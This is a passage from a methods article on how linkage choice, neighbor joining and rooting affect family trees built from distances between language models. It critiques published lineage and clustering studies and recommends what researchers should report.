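| Ward (SciPy heights) | 3 | 7.33 | 9.35 |

No cut of any of these trees gives the two families. All four linkages group A with C only because they all begin by merging the closest pair, so their agreement is not strong evidence that A and C share an origin.

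The cophenetic correlation would not reveal the mistake. It is 0.75 for the average-linkage tree but at most 0.20 for any dendrogram with the correct families, because such a dendrogram has to give all four distances between the families the same height, although they range from 3 to 11.

Grouping A with C misstates their ancestry, but someone looking for models that make the same errors would want them together. Similarity also mattered more than ancestry in *MUSCLE* (Edgar, 2004), a paper on software for aligning protein sequences. Edgar expected neighbor joining to give the better evolutionary tree, but average linkage led to slightly better alignments, probably because similar sequences are easier to align.

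### How neighbor joining recovers the families

Saitou and Nei introduced neighbor joining in 1987. It corrects for the fact that some models are far from everything. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which uses it to compare scientific AI models, sets out the calculation. With n models or groups left, and R(i) as the sum of i's distances to all the others, the steps are:

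1. Give each pair the score Q(i, j) = (n − 2)·d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j), and choose the pair with the lowest score.
2. Connect i and j to a new node, u. The branch to i has length ½·d(i, j) + (R(i) − R(j)) / (2(n − 2)), and the branch to j has the rest of d(i, j).
3. Replace i and j with u, whose distance to any other model k is ½·(d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j)).
4. Repeat until three nodes are left, then connect them at one point.

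In the example, the distances from A add up to 16, as do those from C. The totals for B and D are 24 each. A and B therefore score 2 × 6 − 16 − 24 = −28, while A and C score 2 × 3 − 16 − 16 = −26. The distance of 6 between A and B counts as small because B is even farther from C and D.

The four-model test for trees with unequal branches uses a sum of distances for each way of pairing the models. With only four models, each score is one of these sums minus 40, the total of all six distances.

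| Pairing | Sum of the two distances | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 6 + 6 = 12 | −28 |
| AC and BD | 3 + 11 = 14 | −26 |
| AD and BC | 7 + 7 = 14 | −26 |

Neighbor joining therefore joins A with B or C with D, and both choices lead to the same tree. The branches to A and C have length 1, those to B and D have length 5, and an internal branch of length 1 connects the families. Adding up the branch lengths between any two models gives their original distance exactly. For instance, the distance from B to D is 5 + 1 + 5 = 11.

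A's branch is longer than 0, even though A is B's ancestor, because tuning removed some of the differences between A and C as well as adding new ones. If tuning had only added differences, B would be 6 + 3 = 9 from C instead of 7, and A's branch would have length 0.

Neighbor-joining can tolerate some error in the distances. *Why neighbor-joining works* discusses Atteson's theorem, which guarantees the correct branching if every distance is off by less than half the length of the shortest branch, or 0.5 here. The theorem assumes that a true tree exists and that the distances approximate the path lengths in it, which is far from certain for language models.

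### PhyloLM and the Mistral family

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) took both their distance and their tree method from genetics. They gave models the beginnings of mathematical texts or computer programs and compared the first four characters of each continuation. They settled on 128 prompts with 32 continuations each. The similarity S between two models is the cosine between their tables of frequencies for these four-character strings, and the distance is −log S. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and infinite if the models have no strings in common.

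The study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. According to its methods section, the trees come from neighbor joining, and most are unrooted, meaning they show how models are connected but not where the common ancestor is.

To check the method, the researchers used nine models from the Mistral family whose ancestry the developers had disclosed. They built the tree from only the five models that had no descendants in the set:

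| Model | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHermes 2.5 | OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B |
| H4rmoniousAnthea | OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B |
| TenyxChat | OpenChat 3.5 | Mistral 7B |
| MedChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5 | Mistral 7B |
| DocsGPT 7B | Zephyr 7B Beta | Mistral 7B |

Neighbor joining reproduced the true tree with the mathematical prompts. It found the same branching with the code prompts, but the plotted tree had the root in the wrong place.

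This is evidence that outputs can preserve ancestry, though a random tree would be right 1 time in 15, because five models can form only 15 unrooted trees with two-way branching. The test also doesn't show that neighbor joining was necessary. Single, complete and average linkage would have found the same pairs if the two OpenHermes derivatives were each other's nearest neighbors and so were the two OpenChat derivatives. Running average linkage on the same five models would show whether unequal branches made a difference.

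The larger trees are harder to interpret because they include ancestors alongside their descendants. Mistral 7B, for example, should be at a branching point, but neighbor joining puts every model at a tip. Telles, Araújo and colleagues (*Live neighbor-joining*, 2018) explain that an ancestor gets a branch of length 0 if the distances fit a tree exactly. Real distances rarely do, so they developed a version of the method that can place a sampled item at a branching point.

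They tested it mainly on viruses, which evolve fast enough for ancestors and descendants to be sampled together. In a tree of 20 Zika genomes, it identified seven as ancestors. It placed one of these, with a recorded date of 1997, at the base of a group of African sequences, although others in the group dated back as far as 1968. Release dates could reveal similar problems in trees of language models, since no model can descend from one that did not yet exist.

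### LLM DNA and the speed of evolution

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 305 models from 153 organisations. Each model answered 600 prompts from six public tests. An encoder turned the answers into lists of numbers, and a random projection compressed them into a single list of 128 numbers per model, which the researchers call its DNA. They built a tree from the Euclidean distances between these lists using neighbor joining, then added a root.

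LLM DNA checked its tree against what is known about the models. Models from the same family were usually together, newer designs followed older ones along the branches, and Llama 2 came before Llama 3. This test is looser than the Mistral reconstruction because it doesn't count how many branches are right or wrong.

LLM DNA's main numerical test used pairs of models instead of the tree. It included 83 pairs that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, with 80% of them used to train a classifier. On the rest, the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.79 for one based on PhyloLM's distances. Accuracy fell from about 0.93 to between 0.83 and 0.87 when all the models shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The DNA therefore contains information about relatedness, but a tree can still arrange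 correctly identified relatives in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues also conclude from the branch lengths that "Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than the Llama series". An ultrametric tree could not show this, because it places all three families equally far from the root. Neighbor joining can show such a difference, but there are several reasons to doubt that the branch lengths measure speed.

Speed is change divided by time, but the researchers' argument uses only branch lengths. A family could have longer branches because more time passed between its versions, even if it didn't change faster.

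Behavioural distance also doesn't increase steadily with training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10 mathematics examples, its DNA moved by 0.69. With 10,000 examples it moved by 0.80, only 16% farther for a thousand times as much data. Some of the initial jump may not come from training, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their answers vary between runs.

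The long Qwen branches may partly reflect the format of the answers. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers counted that reasoning as part of the response. Repeating the analysis without the reasoning would show how much of the apparent rate of change remains.

### Choosing a root

An unrooted tree doesn't show which models are older. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that its own output-based method can't determine the direction of descent unless the root is known. Wu and colleagues used midpoint rooting, which places the root halfway along the longest path in the tree (*Assessing the accuracy of phylogenetic rooting methods on prokaryotic gene families*).

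This brings back part of the constant-rate assumption, because it treats the two most distant models as equally far from the ancestor. It happens to work in the four-model tree, where the longest path runs from B to D with length 11 and its midpoint is on the internal branch between the two families. But if heavier tuning had given B a branch of length 9 instead of 5, the longest path would be 15 and its midpoint would be on B's own branch. The top split would then separate B from the other three models, grouping A with C and D even though neighbor joining had connected the models correctly.

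The root can also be placed where its distances to the tips vary least. Mai, Sayyari and Mirarab (2017), in *Minimum variance rooting of phylogenetic trees and implications for species tree reconstruction*, found this more accurate than midpoint rooting in simulations, and argued that it is justified when departures from a constant rate are random. Heavy tuning of particular models causes departures that aren't random. In the original four-model tree, this method ties between B's branch and D's, both of which are wrong, while midpoint rooting finds the correct root.

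Biologists more often use an outgroup, a species known to have split off before all the others. *Triplet-based species tree estimation* describes this method as generally more accurate if researchers can find a suitable outgroup. For a single family, such as the Mistral derivatives, an unrelated base model could serve as the outgroup.

A tree of many developers' models may have no root to find. PhyloLM lists the original Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia models as trained from scratch, so they did not inherit weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from a common ancestor. It also lists Llama 2 and the Qwen1.5 base models as trained from scratch, so a branch between two versions may show how much a developer's products changed, even though neither model descends from the other. Yax and colleagues prefer unrooted trees because they consider a root for all language models "very artificial".

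### Similar models without a common ancestor

Like the linkages, neighbor joining returns a tree for any matrix. If four models are all 1 apart, every pair has the same score, but the software still has to join two of them. The internal branch has length 0, so readers can see the lack of structure only if the published tree shows branch lengths. Some matrices produce negative lengths. In the earlier example where model f is 0.3 from both e and g but e and g are 1 apart, f gets a branch of length −0.2.

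It is also easier to fit the distances closely with an unrooted tree than with a dendrogram, because an unrooted tree has more lengths to adjust. With n models it can have 2n − 3 branch lengths, or 27 for 15 models, compared with 14 heights in a dendrogram. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.988 between its distances and the path lengths in its neighbor-joining tree of human languages. This is strong evidence that the tree summarises the distances well, but a close fit isn't evidence of shared history, as the example of seven models on a single scale showed.

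PhyloLM's trees probably group some models that are similar but not related by descent. With the mathematical prompts, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups, but OPT, Pythia, Falcon and some GPT-3 models were mixed together. The OPT models, the Pythia models and Falcon-RW 1B did not inherit weights from one another. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, which could explain their similar answers.

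LLM DNA produced similar cases. Its classifier marked some pairs as related that Hugging Face did not list as related, and Wu and colleagues attribute many of these to gaps in the site's records. That explanation is convincing for pairs within the Qwen family, but their examples also include Falcon 7B Instruct with Qwen2.5 Coder 7B. PhyloLM's list traces that Falcon model to a base model trained from scratch, so the pair more likely matched because the models behave similarly than because they share descent. If two such models were close enough in the distance matrix, neighbor joining could put them on neighbouring branches, as a linkage could, and allowing unequal branch lengths would not correct the mistake.

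## Published conclusions that rest on one tree

Like the two surveys from the summer of 2026, most papers that cluster language models publish trees built with only one linkage. Some of their conclusions also follow from the distances between pairs of models, and the rest could change under another linkage.

We can often check a group by comparing the lowest similarity between any two members with the highest similarity between a member and an outsider. If the first is higher, the group is a valid cluster. Single, complete and average linkage find every valid cluster, but Ward linkage can miss some. Dreveton and colleagues also prove that if we delete every group that isn't a valid cluster from the first three methods' trees, the same tree is left each time.

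Papers seldom print both numbers, but some give evidence of the same kind. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* reports that the marks of models in the same cluster correlate strongly, and that models in different clusters disagree more. It also reports similar groups from k-means, which doesn't build a tree. This gives some reason to believe in the groups whatever linkage produced the dendrogram.

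### A commercial cluster with an uncertain edge

In an early and influential example, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 680 ambiguous moral dilemmas with two possible actions each, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They put each dilemma in six forms, sampled ten answers to each form, and calculated how often each model chose the first action. They then kept the models that answered with reasonable consistency and certainty, and correlated their frequencies across the dilemmas.

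The resulting tree had two main clusters. The "commercial" cluster contained models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI. The "mixed" cluster contained all the open-source models in the comparison and two models from AI21 Labs. Because AI21 Labs also sells access to its models, commercial status doesn't explain the split. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the split comes from training on human preferences.

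The main text doesn't name the linkage. It also leaves the distance unclear, because the researchers write only that they clustered the correlation coefficients. They may have used one minus the correlation, or compared each model's whole row of correlations with every other model's. These two distances can produce different trees.

One finding that doesn't depend on the choice of linkage is that GPT-4, Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.1 and Google's PaLM 2 model group together, in what the paper calls sub-cluster A. Every pair of them correlates at 0.75 or more, none correlates above 0.28 with any model in the mixed cluster, and linkage doesn't affect these correlations. However, the appendix gives two dilemmas in which GPT-4 strongly preferred the opposite action to the other three.

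The rest of the commercial cluster, sub-cluster B, is less secure. It includes at least one Cohere model, and all its members correlate weakly with models in the mixed cluster. The linkage could decide where such a model goes, as an invented example shows. Suppose model b is at distance 0.5 from all four models in sub-cluster A and at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 from three mixed models. The models in A are 0.2 apart, the mixed models are 0.3 apart, and each model in A is 0.8 from each mixed model. Each distance is one minus a correlation, so Ward linkage uses its square root.

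| Linkage | From b to sub-cluster A | From b to the mixed group | b joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.50 | 0.40 | Mixed group |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.53 | Sub-cluster A |
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.70 | Sub-cluster A |
| Ward (cost) | 0.340 | 0.325 | Mixed group |

A researcher using average or complete linkage would call model b commercial, but with single or Ward linkage it would look related to the open-source models.

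A model like b could even chain the two clusters together. Two models that correlate at only 0.28 can both correlate at 0.8 with a third, and single linkage would then join all three at a height of 0.2. The weak correlations of sub-cluster B rule out such an extreme case here, but the division into two clusters still depends on those models, unlike the agreement within sub-cluster A.

The same caution applies when researchers explain why models group together. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) uses models to score how justifiable behaviours such as divorce or bribery are in different countries. It builds one tree of the models from World Values Survey questions and another from Pew survey questions, with one minus correlation as the distance, but does not name the linkage. One branch contains Llama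 2 70B, Falcon3 7B and GPT-NeoX 20B, and the paper suggests that these models may share training data or architectural features.

Their own trees give a reason to doubt such explanations. GPT-2 is close to GPT-2 Large in the World Values Survey tree, but in the Pew tree it joins Gemma 9B, a much later model from another company, at a low height. If changing the questions can change which model is closest to another, one branch of one tree is weak evidence of shared training.

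The trees also mix two kinds of score. For most models, Mohammadi and colleagues compared the probabilities of opposing moral statements, but they asked GPT-4o for a number. They warn that the two can't be compared directly, yet GPT-4o appears in the tree with the others. It joins near the top, perhaps partly because they scored it differently.

### Seven models and Tanzania

Erdem and Ashok (2025) studied financial preferences in *Artificial Finance*, and their most striking conclusion came from a tree that included both models and countries. They asked seven models 14 questions about money, such as the most they would pay for a 60% chance of winning $10,000. They compared each model's median answers over 100 trials with the median answers of people in a survey of 53 countries.

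The published tree includes 48 countries and the seven models. It uses average linkage, and the distance between any two of them is one minus the correlation between their sets of 14 answers. According to the paper, the models grouped with only one country, Tanzania. Erdem and Ashok suggest this is because AI companies recruit workers in Africa for much of the rating of models' answers, although they acknowledge they can't establish a cause without access to the training data.

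The grouping has some support beyond the one tree. Erdem and Ashok also tried single, complete and average linkage without the correlation distance, and found "broadly similar" clusters for the models. They didn't publish the other trees or report trying Ward linkage.

The published version was chosen for its silhouette score of 0.917, compared with about 0.552 for each of the three alternatives. Average linkage produced both the high score and one of the low ones, so the difference must come from the distance measure rather than the linkage. Silhouette scores computed with different distance measures aren't comparable. One minus correlation behaves like a squared distance, and squaring raises the score even if the groups stay the same. For example, if a model's mean distance to its own group is 0.45 times its mean distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is 0.55. Squaring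 the distances can reduce that ratio to about 0.20, which gives a score of 0.80.

Erdem and Ashok also ran k-means after reducing the answers to three main dimensions, and Tanzania again fell in the models' group. K-means is designed to minimize the total spread within groups, and Ward linkage adds as little of that spread as possible at each merge, so a Ward tree might well put Tanzania there too.

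But this check isn't independent, because the researchers used the tree to set the number of groups at three. Georgia was alone in one group, and 40 other countries formed another. To join the models, Tanzania only had to be nearer to their centre than to the centre of those 40 countries. It might have formed its own group if the researchers had chosen four. The k-means result also covers 42 countries, six fewer than the tree.

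The distance may be a larger problem than the linkage. Some of the 14 answers are in the thousands of dollars and others are below ten. Erdem and Ashok mention standardising the answers only for the analysis behind k-means. If they built the tree from the raw answers, one or two questions could determine almost every correlation.

The paper's summary statistics show how much one question could affect the correlation between profiles. The models offered $5,964 on average for a 60% chance of $10,000, close to its expected value of $6,000. Their average answer to every other question was below $232. A typical profile, made from the median answer to each question across countries and models together, has only $100 for that lottery. Its largest entry is $1,000, the amount people would want in ten years in place of $100 now. The correlation between the models' profile and the typical one is 0.01.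 Changing only the typical profile's lottery price, from $100 to $2,000, raises the correlation to 0.90.

A country could therefore look very similar to the models because its respondents put an unusually high price on one lottery, even if they didn't match the models' price. The published means and standard deviations imply that no country's median for this question reached $3,000, which is half of what most models offered.

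Tanzania might well stay grouped with the models under another linkage. That would make the grouping more believable, but it wouldn't support the proposed reason for it. A better test would start with the correlations between Tanzania and each model, which the paper doesn't report, and the questions that produce them.

### Why accurate models share a branch

In a study of Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues built a tree with average linkage, using one minus agreement over 305 multiple-choice questions as the distance. They concluded that models cluster by capability, not by developer. The tree's main pattern could hold under several linkages and still be misleading.

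Three features of the tree support that reading. The four most accurate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, form a tight cluster. The two least accurate, Nova Lite and Command R, join last. Claude Opus clusters with Gemini rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also made.

Every question has one right option, so two accurate models must often agree. If their accuracies are p and q, both are right on at least p + q − 1 of the questions. Their agreement can't exceed 1 − |p − q|, because one model is right and the other wrong on at least |p − q| of the questions. Gemini scored 0.905 and Opus 0.869, so they agree on at least 77.4% of the questions. Command R scored 0.577, so it can't agree with Gemini on more than 67.2%. Gemini therefore had to be closer to Opus than to Command R, whatever the models' training had in common.

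We can go further by asking what the tree would look like if the models were unrelated. Suppose each model makes its mistakes independently, and two models that both fail choose the same wrong option with probability c. Their expected agreement is

pq + c(1 − p)(1 − q).

For a model with accuracy p, expected agreement with another model increases with that model's accuracy q as long as p is above c/(1 + c), which is never more than ½. All 15 models have accuracies above ½, so each would agree most with the most accurate of the others, regardless of who developed it.

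Average linkage would first join Gemini and Opus, then add the remaining models one at a time in order of accuracy, ending with Nova Lite and Command R. Single and complete linkage would produce the same sequence. This tree would have all three features that Manrique and colleagues describe, even though its models share only a tendency to answer correctly.

In the next table, c is 0.87, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

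| Pair | Lowest possible agreement | Expected if mistakes are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Gemini | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Command R and Gemini | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Command R and Nova Lite | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The strong models form a group because they share answers, but the last two rows show that the weak ones may only be far from all the other models. If the models' mistakes were independent, Command R would agree more with Gemini than with Nova Lite, even though its accuracy is almost the same as Nova Lite's. Two weak models are more often right on different questions, so both can end up at the edge of a tree without resembling each other.

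Real mistakes are not independent. A hard question can mislead many models at once, and two weak models that choose the same tempting wrong option move closer together. Shared training could also have this effect. Evidence for either cause would appear as differences between the actual tree and the one expected from accuracy alone, but the paper doesn't compare the two trees.

Removing the 95 questions that every model answered correctly wouldn't help. All pairs agree on those questions, so removing them multiplies every distance by 305/210, or about 1.45, which makes the tree taller but leaves its groups the same. The shared correct answers that favour strong models are among the other 210 questions.

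The study also has few pairs that could show an effect of developer. Only Anthropic, Qwen and Z.AI have two models each, so just three of the 105 pairs share a developer. Nvidia's Nemotron, which descends from Llama 3.3, adds a fourth related pair. Opus and Sonnet could have agreed on up to 93% of the questions, so a strong family resemblance could have outweighed their difference in accuracy. Opus clustered with Gemini instead, which is some evidence against such a strong resemblance, but one pair isn't enough to show whether training lineage matters in general.

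The linkage matters most for the two outliers. Average linkage joined them to the other 13 models last, so cutting the tree into two groups may give little information about those 13. Complete or Ward linkage might join the outliers to the next weakest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, before merging that group with the strong models. The top split would then separate strong models from weak ones, and the tree would look even more like a ranking of capability.

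### A comparison of four linkages in one sentence

One paper, *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does report trying single, complete, average and Ward linkage on the same data. It presents only the average-linkage results because the four methods reportedly did not produce fundamentally different outcomes.

The study built trees of benchmarks, not models. It ranked 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on each of 37 benchmarks, calculated the Spearman correlation r between each pair of rankings, and used √(2(1 − r)) as the distance. This distance is Euclidean if every model has a score on every benchmark, so Ward linkage is a valid choice.

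However, the paper doesn't show the other trees or report how well the four agree. "Not fundamentally different" could mean that all four trees were identical, or that a few large clusters looked alike. In the earlier seven-model example, every linkage gave the same four groups, yet single and complete linkage agreed little better than chance on how to split the models into two groups.

Many of the paper's conclusions don't need the comparison, because Zan and colleagues checked the correlations within their clusters.

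| Benchmarks | What they test | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA and RACE | Understanding | 0.88 |
| MATH and GSM8K | Mathematics | 0.855 |
| HumanEval and MBPP | Programming | 0.78 |
| Flores and TyDiQA | Multilingual ability | 0.26 |
| SIQA and HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.20 |
| SIQA and PIQA | Common sense | 0.058 |

Two findings do not depend on the tree. A model that does well on one of the two mathematics benchmarks tends to do well on the other, while a high rank on SIQA is only weak evidence of a high rank on PIQA.

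When the researchers repeated the analysis with 30 models of 10 to 20 billion parameters, the largest cluster grew from 24 benchmarks to 34. They took this as a sign that performance on different benchmarks converges as models get larger. But the size of the largest cluster depends heavily on the linkage and on where they cut the tree.

The number of benchmarks also changed, from 37 in the first analysis to 52 in the second, according to the paper. If those counts are right, the largest cluster contained about 65% of the benchmarks both times, so its growth is not evidence of convergence. The average correlation between benchmarks that appear in both analyses would measure convergence more directly, and it wouldn't depend on any linkage.

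No published study appears to have shown the results of all four linkages on one table of distances between language models. Erdem and Ashok come closest, but most of the items in their tree are countries. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the family structure they found isn't specific to one representation, but they tested only average linkage. Cao and colleagues compared three linkages directly, but on tokens instead of models.

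## What to report so that readers can see the effect of linkage

Researchers can show the effect of linkage with little extra work, because they can build a tree with every linkage from the same distance matrix. A useful report would compare these trees. In the earlier example of seven models from developers X, Y and Z, single, average and complete linkage each divided the models into a different pair of families.

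### The minimum record

Six items let a reader rebuild the published tree and try alternatives. The next table lists them for the average-linkage tree of the seven models.

| Item | Entry for the seven models | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance matrix | The 21 distances | Build trees with other linkages |
| Distance formula | Absolute difference between scores | Check whether the distances are Euclidean, as Ward linkage requires |
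| Linkage | Average | Reproduce the tree |
| Software and version | The function's name, its settings and the version number | Find out which algorithm ran |
| Ties | None at any merge | Rule out other trees from the same linkage |
| Cut | Three groups, because there are three developers | Judge whether the researchers chose the number after seeing the tree |

The distance matrix is the most useful item to report, and it fits in a small file even for the 165 models in Bruckner's census. The models' answers are worth publishing too, because readers can't tell from the matrix how much the distances would change with different prompts.

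### Different defaults in common software

The name of the software matters because the default linkage varies. SciPy's linkage function uses single linkage by default. R's hclust function defaults to complete linkage, according to its manual page for version 3.6.0, and so does the faster replacement described in R Documentation's *Fast hierarchical, agglomerative clustering of dissimilarity data*. The clustermap function in seaborn, a Python plotting library, defaults to average linkage.

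| Function | Default linkage | Two families from the seven-model matrix |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy's linkage | Single | abcdef and g |
| R's hclust | Complete | abcd and efg |
| seaborn's clustermap | Average | ab and cdefg |

Three researchers who accepted the defaults could therefore publish three different pairs of families from the same 21 distances.

The functions also differ in the input they take. By default, seaborn treats each row of a table as a list of measurements and calculates Euclidean distances between the rows. If a researcher gives it a finished distance matrix, it calculates distances between rows of distances. SciPy does the same with a square table, but takes finished distances as a single list. For the seven models, entering the square matrix by mistake leaves the average-linkage groups unchanged but raises the first join from 1.8 to 4.8. With other matrices, it can also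 change the groups. Researchers can avoid this mistake by building the tree in SciPy from the list of distances and passing the result to seaborn.

Version numbers matter most for Ward linkage in R. Up to version 3.0.3, the only Ward option, "ward", needed squared distances to follow Ward's criterion, and Murtagh and Legendre (2014) point out that its documentation didn't mention this. If a paper from that period reports only "Ward linkage in R", readers can't tell whether its tree follows the criterion.

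### One linkage, several trees

As in the grapevine data, ties can produce many trees even when the linkage is fixed. Fernández and Gómez also give a small example with four items, whose distances match those between models 1 to 4, with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 7. Models 1 and 2 are 2 apart, as are models 2 and 3, and average linkage can then produce three trees.

| First join | Second join | Last join |
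|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, at 2 | 3 joins them, at 3 | 4 joins them, at 5 |
| 2 and 3, at 2 | 1 joins them, at 3 | 4 joins them, at 5 |
| 1 and 2, at 2 | 3 and 4, at 3 | The two pairs, at 4.5 |

The last tree comes from another tie. After models 1 and 2 merge, model 3's mean distance to that pair is 3, the same as its distance to model 4. If the software joins models 3 and 4, a reader could conclude that model 4 is the closest relative of model 3, although model 2 is closer.

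A single tie can also matter in real data. Fernández and Gómez rebuilt a complete-linkage tree of 23 soils in which soil 3 was equally far from soils 15 and 20. A surveyor had classified five of the soils as brown earths. If soil 3 joined soil 20 first, the smallest group containing all five brown earths had 12 soils, including soils of five other types. If it joined soil 15 first, the smallest such group left out three of the soils of other types.

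A multifurcating dendrogram avoids the choice between tied pairs by letting more than two branches meet at one join. Fernández and Gómez's software merges all groups connected by the smallest distance, regardless of row order. In the four-model example, it joins models 1, 2 and 3 at once and marks the join with a range from 2 to 4, the smallest and largest distances among them. Model 4 joins at 5, its mean distance to the other three. The tree is unique for a given linkage but can still differ between linkages.

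Researchers also have to decide when two distances count as equal. When distances are based on agreement over 305 questions, they change in steps of about 0.003, so a difference in the tenth decimal place is a rounding error. Software that treats this difference as real will break the tie without anyone noticing. Fernández and Gómez's function lets users set the number of digits to compare.

SciPy's documentation warns that it may resolve ties differently from MATLAB, while R's hclust ignores the problem, according to Fernández and Gómez. Researchers can check for an effect by shuffling the rows of the matrix several times and rebuilding the tree each time. When Fernández and Gómez shuffled a set of car data, the cophenetic correlation of the complete-linkage tree changed from 0.7780 to 0.7777. Even a change this small means that the tree is different, unless it is a rounding error. If shuffling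 changes the tree, researchers should publish the multifurcating version or report which groups appear every time.

### Comparing cuts at every number of groups

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) can measure how well the trees' groups agree. Researchers must cut each tree to get those groups, and the ARI can depend heavily on where they cut. The next table compares the seven-model trees at every useful number of groups. It omits Ward linkage because it gives the same groups as complete linkage throughout.

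| Number of groups | Single and average | Single and complete | Average and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers should publish the agreement between linkages for each number of groups, because an average hides the differences at the top of the trees. The average for single and complete linkage is 0.68, which looks like reasonable agreement, but their trees differ in every family larger than a pair.

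A paper should report the group sizes next to these values. A low ARI can mean that two linkages sort the main families differently, or that one linkage leaves a few models in groups of their own, as single linkage did in the earlier example with a bridging model.

### Comparing whole trees by their join heights

Another measure, the correlation between the join heights of two trees, avoids cuts altogether. If we shuffled the models' names on one tree at random, its average would be 0. The results for the seven models are:

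| | Average | Complete | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single** | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| **Complete** | | | 1.00 |

The single-linkage and average-linkage trees have a correlation of 0.88, but when each is cut into two groups, the groupings agree less than random ones would. The last two joins in the single-linkage tree are at heights of 3.4 and 3.7, so close that their order hardly affects the correlation, even though it determines which two families the cut produces.

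The correlation of 0.37 between single and complete linkage is also misleading, because it comes entirely from the pairs ab, cd and ef, which join early in both trees. Across the other 18 pairs of models, the correlation is −0.33. A few very close relatives can therefore make two trees look similar even when their upper branches conflict.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, a November 2026 study, uses this measure to check whether its trees are stable. It compares 12 methods for estimating which training documents influenced a model's output. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets. For each of the 35 cases, they measured how similar the 12 methods were and built a tree of the methods. They repeated this with six definitions of similarity.

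The average correlation between trees for different models and datasets was 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the definition of similarity, but it was only about 0.02 to 0.30 between trees that used different kinds of similarity. The definition of similarity therefore affected the trees much more than the model or dataset did.

The researchers take the higher values as evidence that the trees' structure is largely preserved. That is reasonable for the trees as a whole, but the seven-model example shows that the main families can differ even at 0.88. Publishing the ARI at each number of groups would show whether the main branches also stayed the same. All the trees use average linkage, so the study doesn't test the effect of linkage. The researchers could test it by building each of the 35 trees with several linkages and repeating the same calculation.

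### Keeping only the groups that don't depend on linkage

Researchers can also remove the groups that depend on the linkage. Dreveton and colleagues do this by keeping only valid clusters, which are groups in which each member is closer to every other member than to any outsider.

Valid clusters always fit into a single tree because any two are either separate or one contains the other. Suppose two valid clusters partly overlapped, with model x in both, y only in the first and z only in the second. Then x would have to be closer to y than to z because the first cluster is valid, and closer to z than to y because the second is valid, which is impossible.

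Single, complete and average linkage all find every valid cluster. If A and B are groups inside a valid cluster and Z is a group outside it, every member of A is closer to every member of B than to any member of Z. The smallest, largest and mean distances from A to B are therefore all less than the corresponding distances from A to Z, so parts of the cluster merge with each other before any of them merges with a group outside it.

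Pruning means building a tree with one of these three linkages, testing each group and deleting those that aren't valid. The branches of a deleted group attach to the next group up. Dreveton and colleagues prove that the pruned tree contains exactly the valid clusters, including the single models and the complete set, which are always valid. The three linkages therefore give the same pruned tree. How the software breaks ties doesn't matter either, because the proof holds for any choice among tied pairs.

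We can test a group by checking whether each member is closer to the farthest other member than to the nearest outsider. The next table lists, for every group in the seven-model trees, the member that fails by the most or, if none fails, the one that comes closest to failing.

| Group | Linkages that find it | Member | Farthest other member | Nearest outsider | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
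| ab | All four | b | 2.4 | 3.4 | Kept |
| cd | All four | d | 1.8 | 2.6 | Kept |
| ef | All four | e | 2.0 | 2.6 | Kept |
| cdef | Single, average | c | 6.4 | 3.4 | Deleted |
| efg | Complete, Ward | e | 5.7 | 2.6 | Deleted |
| abcd | Complete, Ward | d | 7.6 | 2.6 | Deleted |
| cdefg | Average | c | 10.1 | 3.4 | Deleted |
| abcdef | Single | f | 12.2 | 3.7 | Deleted |

Only the groups ab, cd and ef remain, and they join g directly at the root. The pruned tree therefore doesn't support a link between developer Y and either X or Z. It also omits developer Z's family, efg, because e is closer to Y's model d than to g.

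Ward linkage gives the same pruned tree here, but not always. In the earlier example with two families of four identical models, it joined a lone model to one family and so missed the valid cluster formed by the two families. Pruning deletes the wrong group but can't restore the missing cluster, so both families and the lone model attach directly to the root. Centroid and median linkage, which also compare groups by their centres, can miss valid clusters too.

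### What pruning can remove by mistake

The test for a valid cluster is so strict that one inaccurate distance can cause pruning to delete a real family. Suppose a measurement error reduces the distance between d and e from 2.6 to 1.9. Average and complete linkage still join e with f at 2.0, but pruning deletes that pair because e now appears closer to d. A small error in a score can have the same effect, since e appears closer to d than to f if its score falls by more than 0.3.

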